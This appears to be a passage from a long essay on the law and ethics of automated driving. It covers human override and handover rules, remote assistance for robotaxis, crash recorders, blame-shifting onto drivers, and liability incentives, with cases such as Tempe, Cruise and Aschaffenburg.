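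Other manufacturers also learn little from lawsuits that end in private. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case about a Model S on Autopilot that had hit a parked fire engine in California, killing the driver. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential, and no jury will hear the evidence. Rule 8 recommends an independent public agency to systematically evaluate accidents involving automated vehicles. It could publish what went wrong even when the companies and the victims have agreed to keep silent.

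## When a human may take over or overrule the vehicle

How a court divides the blame for a crash often depends on whether a person in the vehicle could have taken control, and whether he should have. "Human control" can mean four things. In an override, a person takes control or changes what the vehicle is doing by choice. In a handover, he takes control because the driving system prompts him to. In a remote approval, someone outside the vehicle permits a manoeuvre but does not steer. An order to stop ends the journey and leaves the vehicle to find a place to halt.

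| Intervention | Who decides | Time available | What that person can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The person in the driving seat | Plenty if he simply wants to drive, a second or less if he has noticed a danger | The road and the mirrors, if he is looking |
| Handover | The system asks and the fallback user must respond | Several seconds, or minutes if the system knows of the problem in advance | Whatever he can take in after looking up |
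| Remote approval | A technical supervisor or remote assistant | Seconds to minutes, usually while the vehicle waits | Camera images and data, with a short delay |
| Order to stop | A passenger, a supervisor or sometimes an emergency official | The vehicle begins at once but needs time to find a place | The street, a screen or the scene of an emergency |

A person in the vehicle becomes its driver only through an override or a handover. In remote driving, by contrast, someone steers and brakes from a distance. A British paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), distinguishes this from remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the system keeps driving.

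### Two reasons to let people overrule a car

The Ethics Commission's first reason was personal autonomy. It held that free people may make "objectively unreasonable" decisions, such as driving more aggressively than the system would or exceeding an advisory speed limit. It was also wary of using cars to control what drivers do. In its view, a car may remind a tired driver to rest, but the legislature would have to decide whether to allow one that does not start until he has taken a break.

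Autonomy is a good reason to let people take risks with their own lives, but an aggressive driver also endangers others. Rule 4 balances freedom of choice against other people's freedom and safety. The argument from autonomy therefore supports a right to drive within the traffic laws, but not a right to take the wheel instantly in any condition. Someone who wants to drive for pleasure loses very little if the car first takes ten seconds to check that he is awake.

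The other reason was that a human must be able to take over when the system reaches its limits and can no longer guarantee safe driving. Ten seconds may be far too long in this case, because a driver who sees his car heading for a concrete barrier has to be able to brake or steer immediately.

This reason also assumes that the human will drive better than the system at that moment. But the Commission noted that people lose skills they no longer practise. Its bibliography includes the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate while taking away their practice. A driver who has not steered for months may have to take over in a snowstorm.

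Section 1a of the German Road Traffic Act gives the driver of a Level 3 car the right to override or switch off the system at any time. The driver must also take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request, or when obvious circumstances show that it is no longer working as intended. In Goethe-Institut's *A Question of Individual Cases?*, the legal researcher Max Tauschhuber notes that the law does not define how alert the driver must stay before taking over, so the courts will have to define it.

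### Rules 16, 17 and 19

Rule 16 requires a clear distinction between a driverless system and one that a driver can overrule. If there is a driver, the controls and displays must always show whether the driver or the system is in charge. The vehicle must also record handovers, which helps to prove later who was driving. The immediate purpose is to prevent situations in which neither the driver nor the system is driving, for example because the driver has brushed a switch and turned the system off without noticing.

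Rule 17 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving requires vehicles to be designed so that an abrupt handover to the driver is almost never necessary. The commission's reason was that a driver who might have to take over at any instant would get no benefit from the automation, but safety is a better reason. Under the same rule, systems should adapt to the way people communicate, so that people don't have to adapt to the machine.

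Under rule 19, the vehicle must reach a "safe condition" in an emergency without human help. The Commission described this as an exception for cases when there is no time to hand over. Suppose a lorry loses its load 80 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h. If the system brakes immediately at 8 m/s², the car stops after 48 metres. If it instead hands over to a driver it has allowed to look away, and he needs 2.7 seconds to respond, the car covers 75 metres before he brakes and hits the load at about 95 km/h. A fully attentive driver might do better.

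Pulling over to stop is not always safe, however. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software classified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Moving to the roadside is sensible after most minor collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

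Rule 19 called for an internationally agreed definition of a safe condition, and regulators are still working on one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada proposed in September 2026 that manufacturers list the possible stopping positions, such as in the lane, on the hard shoulder or in a parking space, and that the system be required to select one. The engineering organisation SAE had earlier objected to draft guidance that seemed to accept a lower standard for systems without a fallback user. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that every system leaving its operating domain should aim for a safe location that complies with the traffic rules. Regulators have postponed deciding what happens if a stopped vehicle's position contributes to a later collision.

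### How long people need to take over

Most of the evidence on handovers comes from driving simulators. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich published "*Take over!*", an experiment in which 32 people worked on a tablet while the simulated car drove itself. The system then asked them to take over either five or seven seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. People given five seconds decided faster but drove worse, checking their mirrors less and braking more.

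Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to act after a request to take over, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took longer when holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, and faster once they had experienced a handover.

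Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton thought tests of urgent takeovers gave too favourable a picture of how drivers resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), they let 26 drivers resume control at their own pace on a simulated motorway. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The typical driver needed about four and a half seconds with nothing else to do and about six while reading.

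These results are compatible because drivers can grab the wheel quickly in an emergency, but they do so before they have understood the traffic around them. Researchers usually record the first movement of the wheel or pedals, which is weak evidence of whether the driver knows what is in the next lane. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily again.

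At 130 km/h a car travels 98 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 900 metres in 26. Real drivers may be slower to respond than volunteers in a simulator, who expect something to happen within the hour, because a car owner may have gone months without a request to take over.

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which covers Level 3 cars, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts to stop by itself. Most people in the experiments would respond in time. But if one driver in 50 needed longer and a fleet made a million requests a year, 20,000 of them would end with the car stopping by itself. Manufacturers therefore have to design for that stop as a routine event.

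### The Tempe crash

Relying on a human is more dangerous when the system usually works well. According to the UN regulation on driver assistance, published by EUR-Lex, drivers tend to supervise a system less closely the better it is. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018 had an employee behind the wheel whose job was to watch the road, unlike a fallback user, who may look away until the system signals that it needs help.

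The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

- 5.6 seconds before the impact, the sensors detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.
- 1.2 seconds before, after repeatedly reclassifying her, the software identified an imminent collision. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to prevent the car from braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act during that time.
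- 0.2 seconds before, the pause ended and an alarm sounded. Because full braking could no longer prevent the collision, Uber's design called only for gradual slowing.
- 0.02 seconds before, the operator turned the wheel. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Video from the car showed that the operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had made her inattention more dangerous by cutting the crew of its test cars from two people to one and switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

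### Asking for help when the system is unsure

A rule that hands control to a human when the system has low confidence works only if the system detects the problem early. It can detect minutes ahead that a motorway will end or that heavy rain is coming, so a handover is reasonable in those cases. If a tyre bursts or a pedestrian steps out, there is no time for a handover, and rule 19 applies. If the software mistakes a lorry for an overhead sign, it may do so with high confidence and never request a handover.

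A manufacturer could make the system alert the driver earlier and more often. Suppose that only one doubtful situation in 200 would end in a crash without human help. If the system alerted the driver every time, it would interrupt him needlessly in the other 199, and he would learn to take the alerts less seriously. But if it waited until a crash was nearly certain, he would have too little time to respond, as happened with Uber's system.

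Slowing down is often better than asking a human to take over. A car that is uncertain about an object 60 metres ahead reaches it in 2.2 seconds at 100 km/h but in 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h. The extra time lets its sensors collect more data and gives a human longer to react if one is still needed. The car should therefore never wait for a handover before responding, since it can brake and sound the alarm at the same time.

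### The Aschaffenburg case

When a system allows the driver to override it, the software may have to distinguish a deliberate movement of the steering wheel from an involuntary one. In 2012 a man driving a car with a lane-keeping assistant had a stroke and lost consciousness at the edge of Alzenau, near Aschaffenburg in Bavaria. He kept hold of the wheel and jerked it to the right, which would have taken the car into some bushes. The assistant steered the car back onto the road, and it continued into the town at high speed, killing a young woman and her child.

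Eric Hilgendorf, who led the Ethics Commission's group on unavoidable harm, often uses the case in his teaching on robots and the law. Tauschhuber, who works at Hilgendorf's research centre, told the Goethe-Institut that probably nothing would have happened if the car had followed the driver's movement. He also thinks nobody could have held the driver at fault, because the stroke was unforeseeable.

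This case does not show that a car should always obey the steering wheel. The unconscious man could just as easily have pulled it to the left, into oncoming traffic, and the same assistant would then have saved lives. He did not decide to turn the wheel, so the autonomy argument gives no reason to follow the movement. He also knew nothing about the road that the software did not.

The assistant's main weakness was that it could correct the steering but not take over the driving. It kept an unconscious man's car in its lane at full speed when the car needed to stop. A system that overrules a driver's movement because he seems unfit to drive should also be able to stop the vehicle.

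Pressing a pedal can be as ambiguous as gripping a steering wheel. In the Benavides case, McGee's foot on the accelerator overrode Autopilot's speed limit while he was reaching for his phone. He was conscious, so his pressure on the pedal was closer to a command than the stroke victim's grip. But neither action showed that the person was ready to drive. A car needs other evidence for that, such as where the person is looking, how they are sitting and whether they respond to a signal.

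### The UN rules on fallback users

The UN rules of June 2026 distinguish systems that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2). According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 system must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the new UN term for a minimal risk condition.

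Manufacturers must also guard against foreseeable misuse. Inside Global Tech gives the example of a car that disables its manual controls while the system is driving. In such a car, the user can only request an override, which the system then has to process. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, insists that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. It also wants the fallback user's role to be the same under different regulations.

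In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation in Brussels, proposed amendments to the UN text. They were concerned that manufacturers might misread the text as requiring a system to begin switching itself off whenever a user asked to drive. Under their proposal, an ADSF-2 system may begin switching itself off only if it can assess the user as available to drive.

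Suppose a woman is asleep in a private car that needs no fallback user but still has a steering wheel. She wakes on the motorway and presses the button to drive herself. According to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs, the amendments would have the following effects:

1. The system responds to her request but first checks whether she is available. If she is not, it keeps driving.
2. If she is, the procedure begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. A film that the car was showing her stops.
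3. She must be in a position to operate the controls, look at the relevant parts of the road and respond appropriately. Touching the steering wheel is no longer the test.
4. As she takes control, the system gradually reduces its own steering and braking. If this makes the car's movement unsafe, it can increase them again.
5. If she is still not properly engaged when the time runs out, the system ends the procedure and tells her why. Because she made the request herself, it may simply go on driving.

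If the system had started the procedure instead, it would have to intensify its warnings when she failed to respond and finally stop the car. Another amendment, which puts rule 19 in more technical language, would require ADSF-1 systems to stop by themselves if there was too little time for a safe handover. An early notice to get ready would not count as the start of the procedure, so manufacturers could warn people well in advance.

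The proposal restricts human control, but it is compatible with the Commission's argument from autonomy. The system would check whether the user is able to drive, not whether her decision is wise. A user who is awake and wants to drive for pleasure would get control, even if the system is the safer driver.

Letting the software refuse a passenger's request for control is harder to justify when the system has missed a danger. Suppose a passenger sees a barrier that the system has failed to detect. If the camera that monitors her cannot see her eyes behind sunglasses, the software may refuse her request even though she is right. But people who have just woken up or are drunk will probably request control far more often than alert passengers will spot a danger the system has missed. A separate emergency brake would help in some of these cases, because a passenger can use one safely without being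 fit to steer.

The amendments are still proposals. The UN group responsible for them holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

### The German technical supervisor

Driverless vehicles have no driver who can take over, but international road traffic rules still call for a human who can switch the system off. The German act of 2021 therefore created the role of technical supervisor. The German law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that the vehicle's keeper must provide a supervisor who has suitable qualifications, such as an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate, and additional training. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly and may be responsible for several at once.

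Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act sets out how the vehicle and the supervisor work together. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane of a driverless shuttle, which could pass only by crossing a solid line:

1. The shuttle stops in a minimal risk condition, because it may not break a traffic rule on its own authority.
2. It proposes a way past the lorry and sends the supervisor data about the situation.
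3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it does not endanger traffic.
4. The shuttle checks the approved manoeuvre itself. If it would endanger anyone, whether in traffic or not, the shuttle must refuse and remain in a minimal risk condition.

The supervisor can also make the vehicle stop safely at any time by switching off the driving system. If the radio connection fails, the vehicle must stop without waiting for an instruction. The vehicle can reject any instruction to move, but not an instruction to stop.

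The veto makes sense because the supervisor's information is always slightly out of date. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late and the supervisor takes another second to respond, a cyclist riding at 20 km/h has moved about seven metres. The shuttle's own sensors can detect her before it pulls out.

The veto is less useful when the shuttle misperceives its surroundings. If its sensors have missed a cyclist behind the lorry, they will probably miss her again when the shuttle checks the instruction. If they mistake a plastic bag for a solid obstacle, the shuttle may refuse a harmless manoeuvre and go on blocking the road. The act also does not specify how much risk counts as endangering someone. As with the property rule, the threshold cannot be zero, because the vehicle would then never move.

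### Remote assistance for robotaxis

American robotaxi companies use a similar arrangement. When a Waymo car cannot determine something, such as whether a road is closed, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who sees the car's camera images and a model of its surroundings. The assistant can answer the question or suggest a path. Waymo says the car remains in control and can reject the suggestion. In February 2026 the company told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars.

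A remote assistant may have more time to decide than a driver during a handover, but can still be wrong. According to a preliminary NTSB report, a Waymo car in Austin sent a remote assistant a query in January 2026 about whether a stopped school bus had its warning signals on. The assistant incorrectly answered no, and the car drove past. Letting the car veto the assistant, as in the German model, might not have prevented this, because the car was relying on the assistant to determine whether the signals were on.

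Remote assistance can also break down when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests piled up, and cars waiting at junctions for answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

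Assistants can fall behind when many cars ask for help at once. If each question takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. If a power cut leads to 200 questions a minute, the queue grows by 60 cars every minute. After five minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will stand still for more than two minutes. Hiring more assistants would help, but a company would need a very large reserve for a few hours a year. Waymo instead changed its software to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This reduces human involvement in a situation where the company had originally thought a second opinion worthwhile.

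A stationary car can also block a fire engine. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances. According to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, the department said that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said in an interview reprinted in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that when emergency crews arrive, "they're not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off."

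Morrison planned to meet the developers and wants binding requirements, with tests of how the vehicles behave, in place before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. California moved faster, with a state law that took effect in July 2026. Emergency officials there can tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply. An official at a fire can see things that the cars' sensors and the remote assistants cannot, such as where the next fire engine will have to park.

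Federal policy may also remove one way for people at the scene to help. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that humans will never drive, such as Tesla's planned Cybercab. A firefighter can get into a stalled robotaxi and move it if it has ordinary controls and the company has unlocked them. When the vehicle has no pedals or steering wheel, the crew has to reach the company, wait for the vehicle to respond or push it out of the way.

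## Where the rules pull against each other

A steering wheel lets a firefighter move a stalled robotaxi, but it also lets the manufacturer argue after every crash that the person in the driving seat should have intervened. The right to override then conflicts with the rule that the manufacturer is responsible for what happens. It can also conflict with the priority of life, and the manufacturer's duty to pay can conflict with the property rule.

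### The human as crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the flight computer handed primary control to the pilots and dropped some of its automatic protections. One pilot pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft. The crew never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the sensors froze. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. The two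 junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in automated aircraft, which pilots mainly monitor.

Elish blames part of this pattern on certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so if the pilot then fails to do so, only his error is recorded as a fault. The same could happen with a Level 3 car that gives ten seconds' notice. It would meet its specification even if the driver needed longer to understand the traffic.

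At Level 2, the law assigns responsibility to the human from the start. The UN regulation on driver assistance, published in EUR-Lex, treats the driver's involvement as making up for the system's inability to fully follow some traffic rules.

Elish relies on a few well-known accidents and the press coverage of them, and she writes about public blame, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned. The Benavides jury put a third of the fault on Tesla, so juries do not always accept that the driver alone is to blame.

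The Tempe crash fits Elish's account better. Within days, long before investigators had finished, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. The operator was the only person convicted. She had been looking down and deserved some of the blame, but Uber's decisions had made her inattention more dangerous. Elish adds that people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights. For example, such a driver would not ask a lawyer whether the car was defective.

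### Control that changes hands just before impact

If responsibility depended only on who had control at the moment of impact, a manufacturer could escape it by programming the system to switch off when a crash became likely. In the Benavides case, Autopilot switched off about 1.65 seconds before the collision. At 62 mph, the car travelled about 46 metres in that time, and a car braking fully from that speed needs about 48 metres to stop on a dry road.

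American reporting rules close this loophole for crash statistics. Under the order described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Companies must report a crash within five days if it involves a death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Level 3 and above, they must also do so if a vehicle is towed. NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,400 on automated driving systems.

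The 30-second limit works for finding defects, but it would be a poor test of responsibility. If a woman takes over because she feels like driving and runs a red light 25 seconds later, the crash is counted even though the system had nothing to do with it. But if a driver is still steering unsteadily after a handover, as those in the Merat study were, and drifts into the next lane after 32 seconds, the crash is not counted, even though the handover may have caused it.

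To divide the blame fairly, a court has to know whether the car or the human started the change of control, how much warning the human had and what the human could see.

### What a recorder can settle

Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report for the British transport department, explain that ordinary crash recorders may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist because they typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags. Chen and Hynd recommend a separate recorder for driving systems, similar to an aircraft's black box, that also logs less violent events.

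The UN rules of June 2026 adopt this idea. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, from the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, calls for two kinds of record:

- Time stamps show when the system was switched on or off, when it left its operating domain and when it began a fallback response, such as stopping by itself.
- During a collision or another triggering event, the recorder also saves a continuous series of data on the vehicle's movement and from its sensors.

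According to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, the drafters moved this guidance into an annex of the rules. Amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs show that they also required images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. In rule 16, the Ethics Commission had asked for internationally standardised logs so that a car's records would remain usable after it crossed a border.

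Such a log protects a driver whose car asked for help one second before the impact, but it also incriminates one who ignored a request for ten seconds. The law firm Noerr called a car that must "testify against the driver" a nightmare in *No newspaper reading, please* (2016), a comment on Dobrindt's draft law. It pointed out that the other side's insurer could demand the data and use the driver's slow response against him. The act that parliament passed in 2017 kept this access for people who need the data for a claim. Drivers lose privacy as a result, but a driver who had no time to react needs the record most, because without it he has only his word against the company's.

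The driver must be able to read the recorded data. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would make it retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. The car would display whether the system had been switched on or off, but data protection rules could limit access to the times when this happened. Those times matter in a dispute over a late handover, since "system off" could mean off for a minute or for half a second.

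Even a complete log leaves gaps. If, ten seconds before a crash, a car travelling at 100 km/h asks its driver to take over, the mandatory images begin three seconds later, when the car has travelled another 83 metres, so they can't show what the road looked like at the time of the request. Steering data don't show whether the driver had understood the situation, and speed and braking data don't show why the planner preferred one path to another.

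Chen and Hynd write that a log showing the system in control would make the manufacturer legally liable, or in Great Britain the authorised self-driving entity. That claim is too strong for countries such as Germany, where the log proves who was driving but the manufacturer is liable only if the product was defective.

### An occupant who saves himself

Suppose a Level 3 car comes round a bend and finds a pedestrian lying in its lane. It can steer into a wall, with a 5% chance of seriously injuring its belted driver, or brake in its lane, with a 60% chance of seriously injuring the pedestrian. The system steers towards the wall, but the driver seizes the wheel and steers back into the lane.

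German law lets the driver override the car at any time and makes no exception for this case, so the car will carry out his command. The ban on favouring occupants applies to the software of driverless vehicles, not to a person at the wheel. If he injures the pedestrian, he acts unlawfully, and a court may be reluctant to excuse him for avoiding a 5% risk by imposing one of 60%.

Deliberate choices of this kind must be rare, because the driver would have to recognise what the car was doing and decide against it within a second or two. Drivers are more likely to act by reflex, turning away from a wall without considering who is in the car's new path.

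A human has a stronger claim to override the car in a slower emergency. Suppose two men stand in front of a car at night and hammer on its windows. The driving system will not move while anyone blocks the way. If the men are attacking the passenger, the law of self-defence may allow her to use some force against them, though not to run over a bystander. The software cannot determine whether that force is justified. The passenger has enough time for a proper handover, so she can take control and be responsible for how she uses it.

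Which of the two rules takes priority could therefore depend on how much time is left. In the last second before a collision, the car should put protecting life ahead of obeying someone who grabs the wheel, because checking whether that person is fit to drive takes longer than the emergency lasts. When there is time for a handover, the human should decide. The amendments that several countries proposed in October 2026 would roughly do this for vehicles that need no fallback user.

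### The ethical knob

An occupant could also decide in advance how far the car should favour him. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a control with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. In a more detailed version, the user gives a passenger's life a weight x between 0 and 1, and the life of a person outside gets 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's chance of dying and takes the path with the lower result.

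At x = 0.6, a passenger counts one and a half times as much as a pedestrian. If swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian, the weighted risks are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying is only 70%, the weighted risk of staying on course falls to 0.28 and the car doesn't swerve. With equal weights, it would still have swerved. A user who valued his own life 99 times as highly as a pedestrian's would accept the pedestrian's certain death to avoid a 2% risk of his own.

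The case for the knob is partly commercial. If the law made every car impartial, some people might refuse to buy one. If manufacturers could choose, they would compete by protecting their customers. In surveys from 2015, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

Contissa and colleagues also argue that the knob would move responsibility from the manufacturer to the user. In many countries, a programmer who chooses between strangers could not rely on the defence of necessity, because he is not saving himself. A passenger who picks the egoistic setting might avoid punishment because he is trying to save his own life, but he could still owe compensation, and his insurer would probably charge him more. The manufacturer would be liable only if the knob allowed an illegal setting.

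The weak point in "The Ethical Knob" is its use of the necessity defence. The paper accepts that necessity normally requires a present danger, but a man who turns a knob in his driveway is not in danger and has as much time to think as the programmer. The paper replies that he anticipated the danger. However, it also holds that choosing in advance removes the difference between killing and letting die, a distinction that a driver in an emergency could invoke. If the user loses that argument because he chose in advance, it is hard to see why he should keep the necessity defence. The paper does doubt that necessity would cover extreme settings.

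A higher premium would not deter many users either. Suppose a car meets such a dilemma once in ten billion kilometres and drives 13,000 kilometres a year. Even if the egoistic setting killed someone outside the car every time and each death cost the insurer €3 million, the extra premium would be about four euros a year.

The altruistic end has its own problem, because the user may be choosing for other people. A father who sets x to 0.1 also lowers the weight given to the child in the back seat, who has not agreed to the setting.

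EU law largely settles whether a driverless car may favour its passengers, because its software may not rank people outside the car below those inside. A manufacturer could still sell a knob that lets the user choose any setting from altruistic, which favours people outside the car, to impartial, but few customers would pay for one. If the knob also had settings that favour passengers, the manufacturer would be liable along with the user, according to the analysis by Contissa and colleagues.

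### Who pays for the parked car

The property rule and manufacturer responsibility can conflict over money. In the earlier example, a car can either swerve into an empty parked car, causing €30,000 of damage, or brake in its lane and risk hurting a pedestrian. A manufacturer that pays for all damage and considers only its costs will program the car to brake whenever the chance of injury times the compensation is below €30,000. The compensation figures in the table are invented.

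| Possible injury | Compensation | When braking is cheaper for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Bruise | €1,000 | Always |
| Broken wrist | €15,000 | Always |
| Death of someone without dependants | €25,000 | Always |
| Severe brain injury | €3 million | If the chance is below 1% |

The third row is low because German law gives close relatives only a modest sum for their grief, whereas a severely injured person may need decades of care. If a fleet faced the choice a thousand times a year, and braking carried a 1% chance of breaking someone's wrist, swerving would cost €30 million a year, while braking would cost €150,000 and result in ten broken wrists.

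This incentive appears only if the manufacturer pays for property damage even when its product has no defect. Under German law the keeper's insurer normally pays instead, and it would struggle to prove a defect in a car that swerved to protect a person as designed. The incentive is strongest for a robotaxi company that builds, owns and insures its own fleet, or for a manufacturer that promises, like Volvo, to accept full liability.

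Crash statistics have a similar effect. Under the American order, swerving into a parked car and causing €30,000 of damage always leads to a report, while accepting a 1% risk to a pedestrian leads to one only about once in a hundred cases. A company that wants a low crash count therefore has a reason to accept the risk to the pedestrian.

Higher damages for injuries cannot solve the problem. A court would have to award €300 million for a bruise to make braking as expensive as swerving when the chance of a bruise is one in 10,000.

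Changing who pays for the property is easier. German civil law already requires owners to tolerate damage to their belongings if this averts a much greater harm, and gives them a claim to compensation. If all motor insurers paid such claims from a common pool, hitting a parked car would cost the manufacturer nothing. But the manufacturer would have no financial reason to stop its cars from swerving to avoid shadows, so the pool should be able to reclaim the money from the manufacturer when the software had no reasonable grounds to expect a person.

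The pool would have to judge those grounds by what the sensors could detect at the time. If the manufacturer had to pay whenever the supposed person turned out to be something else, it would again gain by ignoring uncertain detections. An approval test is more direct, because the authority can run the planner through a few hundred such scenes and refuse approval if the car endangers people to protect property, however much money that would save the company.

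### A child or a bag

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving through a town at 50 km/h while its fallback user reads an email. Something enters the road ten metres ahead. The software estimates a 20% probability that it is a child and 80% that it is a plastic bag. An empty car is parked to the right. The estimates of serious injury in the table are invented.

| Path | Risk to a possible child | Risk to the fallback user | Property damage |
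|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 12% | 0 | None |
| Brake in the lane | 3% | 0 | None |
| Brake and steer into the parked car | 0 | 0.5% | €20,000 |

The 3% is the 20% probability that the object is a child times a 15% chance that the slower impact would seriously injure her.

The rule on human control gives way first, because the car will reach the object in less than a second, far too soon for the fallback user to take over. The system must therefore act while it sounds the alarm.

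The property rule then favours steering into the parked car, because the 0.5% risk to the fallback user is lower than the 3% risk to the child. If the probability of a child were below about 3.3%, steering into the parked car would endanger the user more than braking would endanger the child, and the car should brake in its lane even if the parked car were worthless. A planner that priced a serious injury at €1 million and weighed it against the property damage would steer into the parked car only if the probability of a child were above about 17%. At 10%, it would therefore brake, although rule 7 requires the car to swerve.

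At a probability of 20%, equal treatment does not stop the car from protecting the child. The software may recognise her as a child and predict how she will move, but it would steer into the parked car without giving her extra weight for her age. It would brake in the lane only if it counted the fallback user's injury more than six times as heavily as hers. Age could change the decision only in a narrow range of probabilities. If an adult had a 10% chance of serious injury in the same impact, then at a probability of 4% the car would steer away from a possible child but brake in its lane for a possible adult. Whether rule 9 allows this difference depends on whether the rule covers injury estimates.

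None of this binds the manufacturer under German law, because the act's priority for life and its ban on weighing personal characteristics do not apply to Level 3 cars.

The manufacturer remains responsible even if the fallback user looks up at the alarm and jerks the wheel to the left 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car must obey him, so the log will show a human in control at the end. It should also show that the car had already begun its emergency manoeuvre and that he had no time to understand it. Treating him as the driver who caused the crash would make him a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system he had little control over.

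If the fallback user does nothing, the car hits the parked car, and in four cases out of five the images will show a plastic bag. The keeper's insurer pays the €20,000 and should not be able to recover it from the manufacturer merely because there was no child. If it could, then at a 10% probability of a child, steering into the parked car would cost the manufacturer an expected €23,000: €18,000 for property and €5,000 for the fallback user's risk, at €1 million per serious injury. Braking in the lane would cost €15,000, so the manufacturer would save money by programming the car to brake, which puts people at three times the risk.
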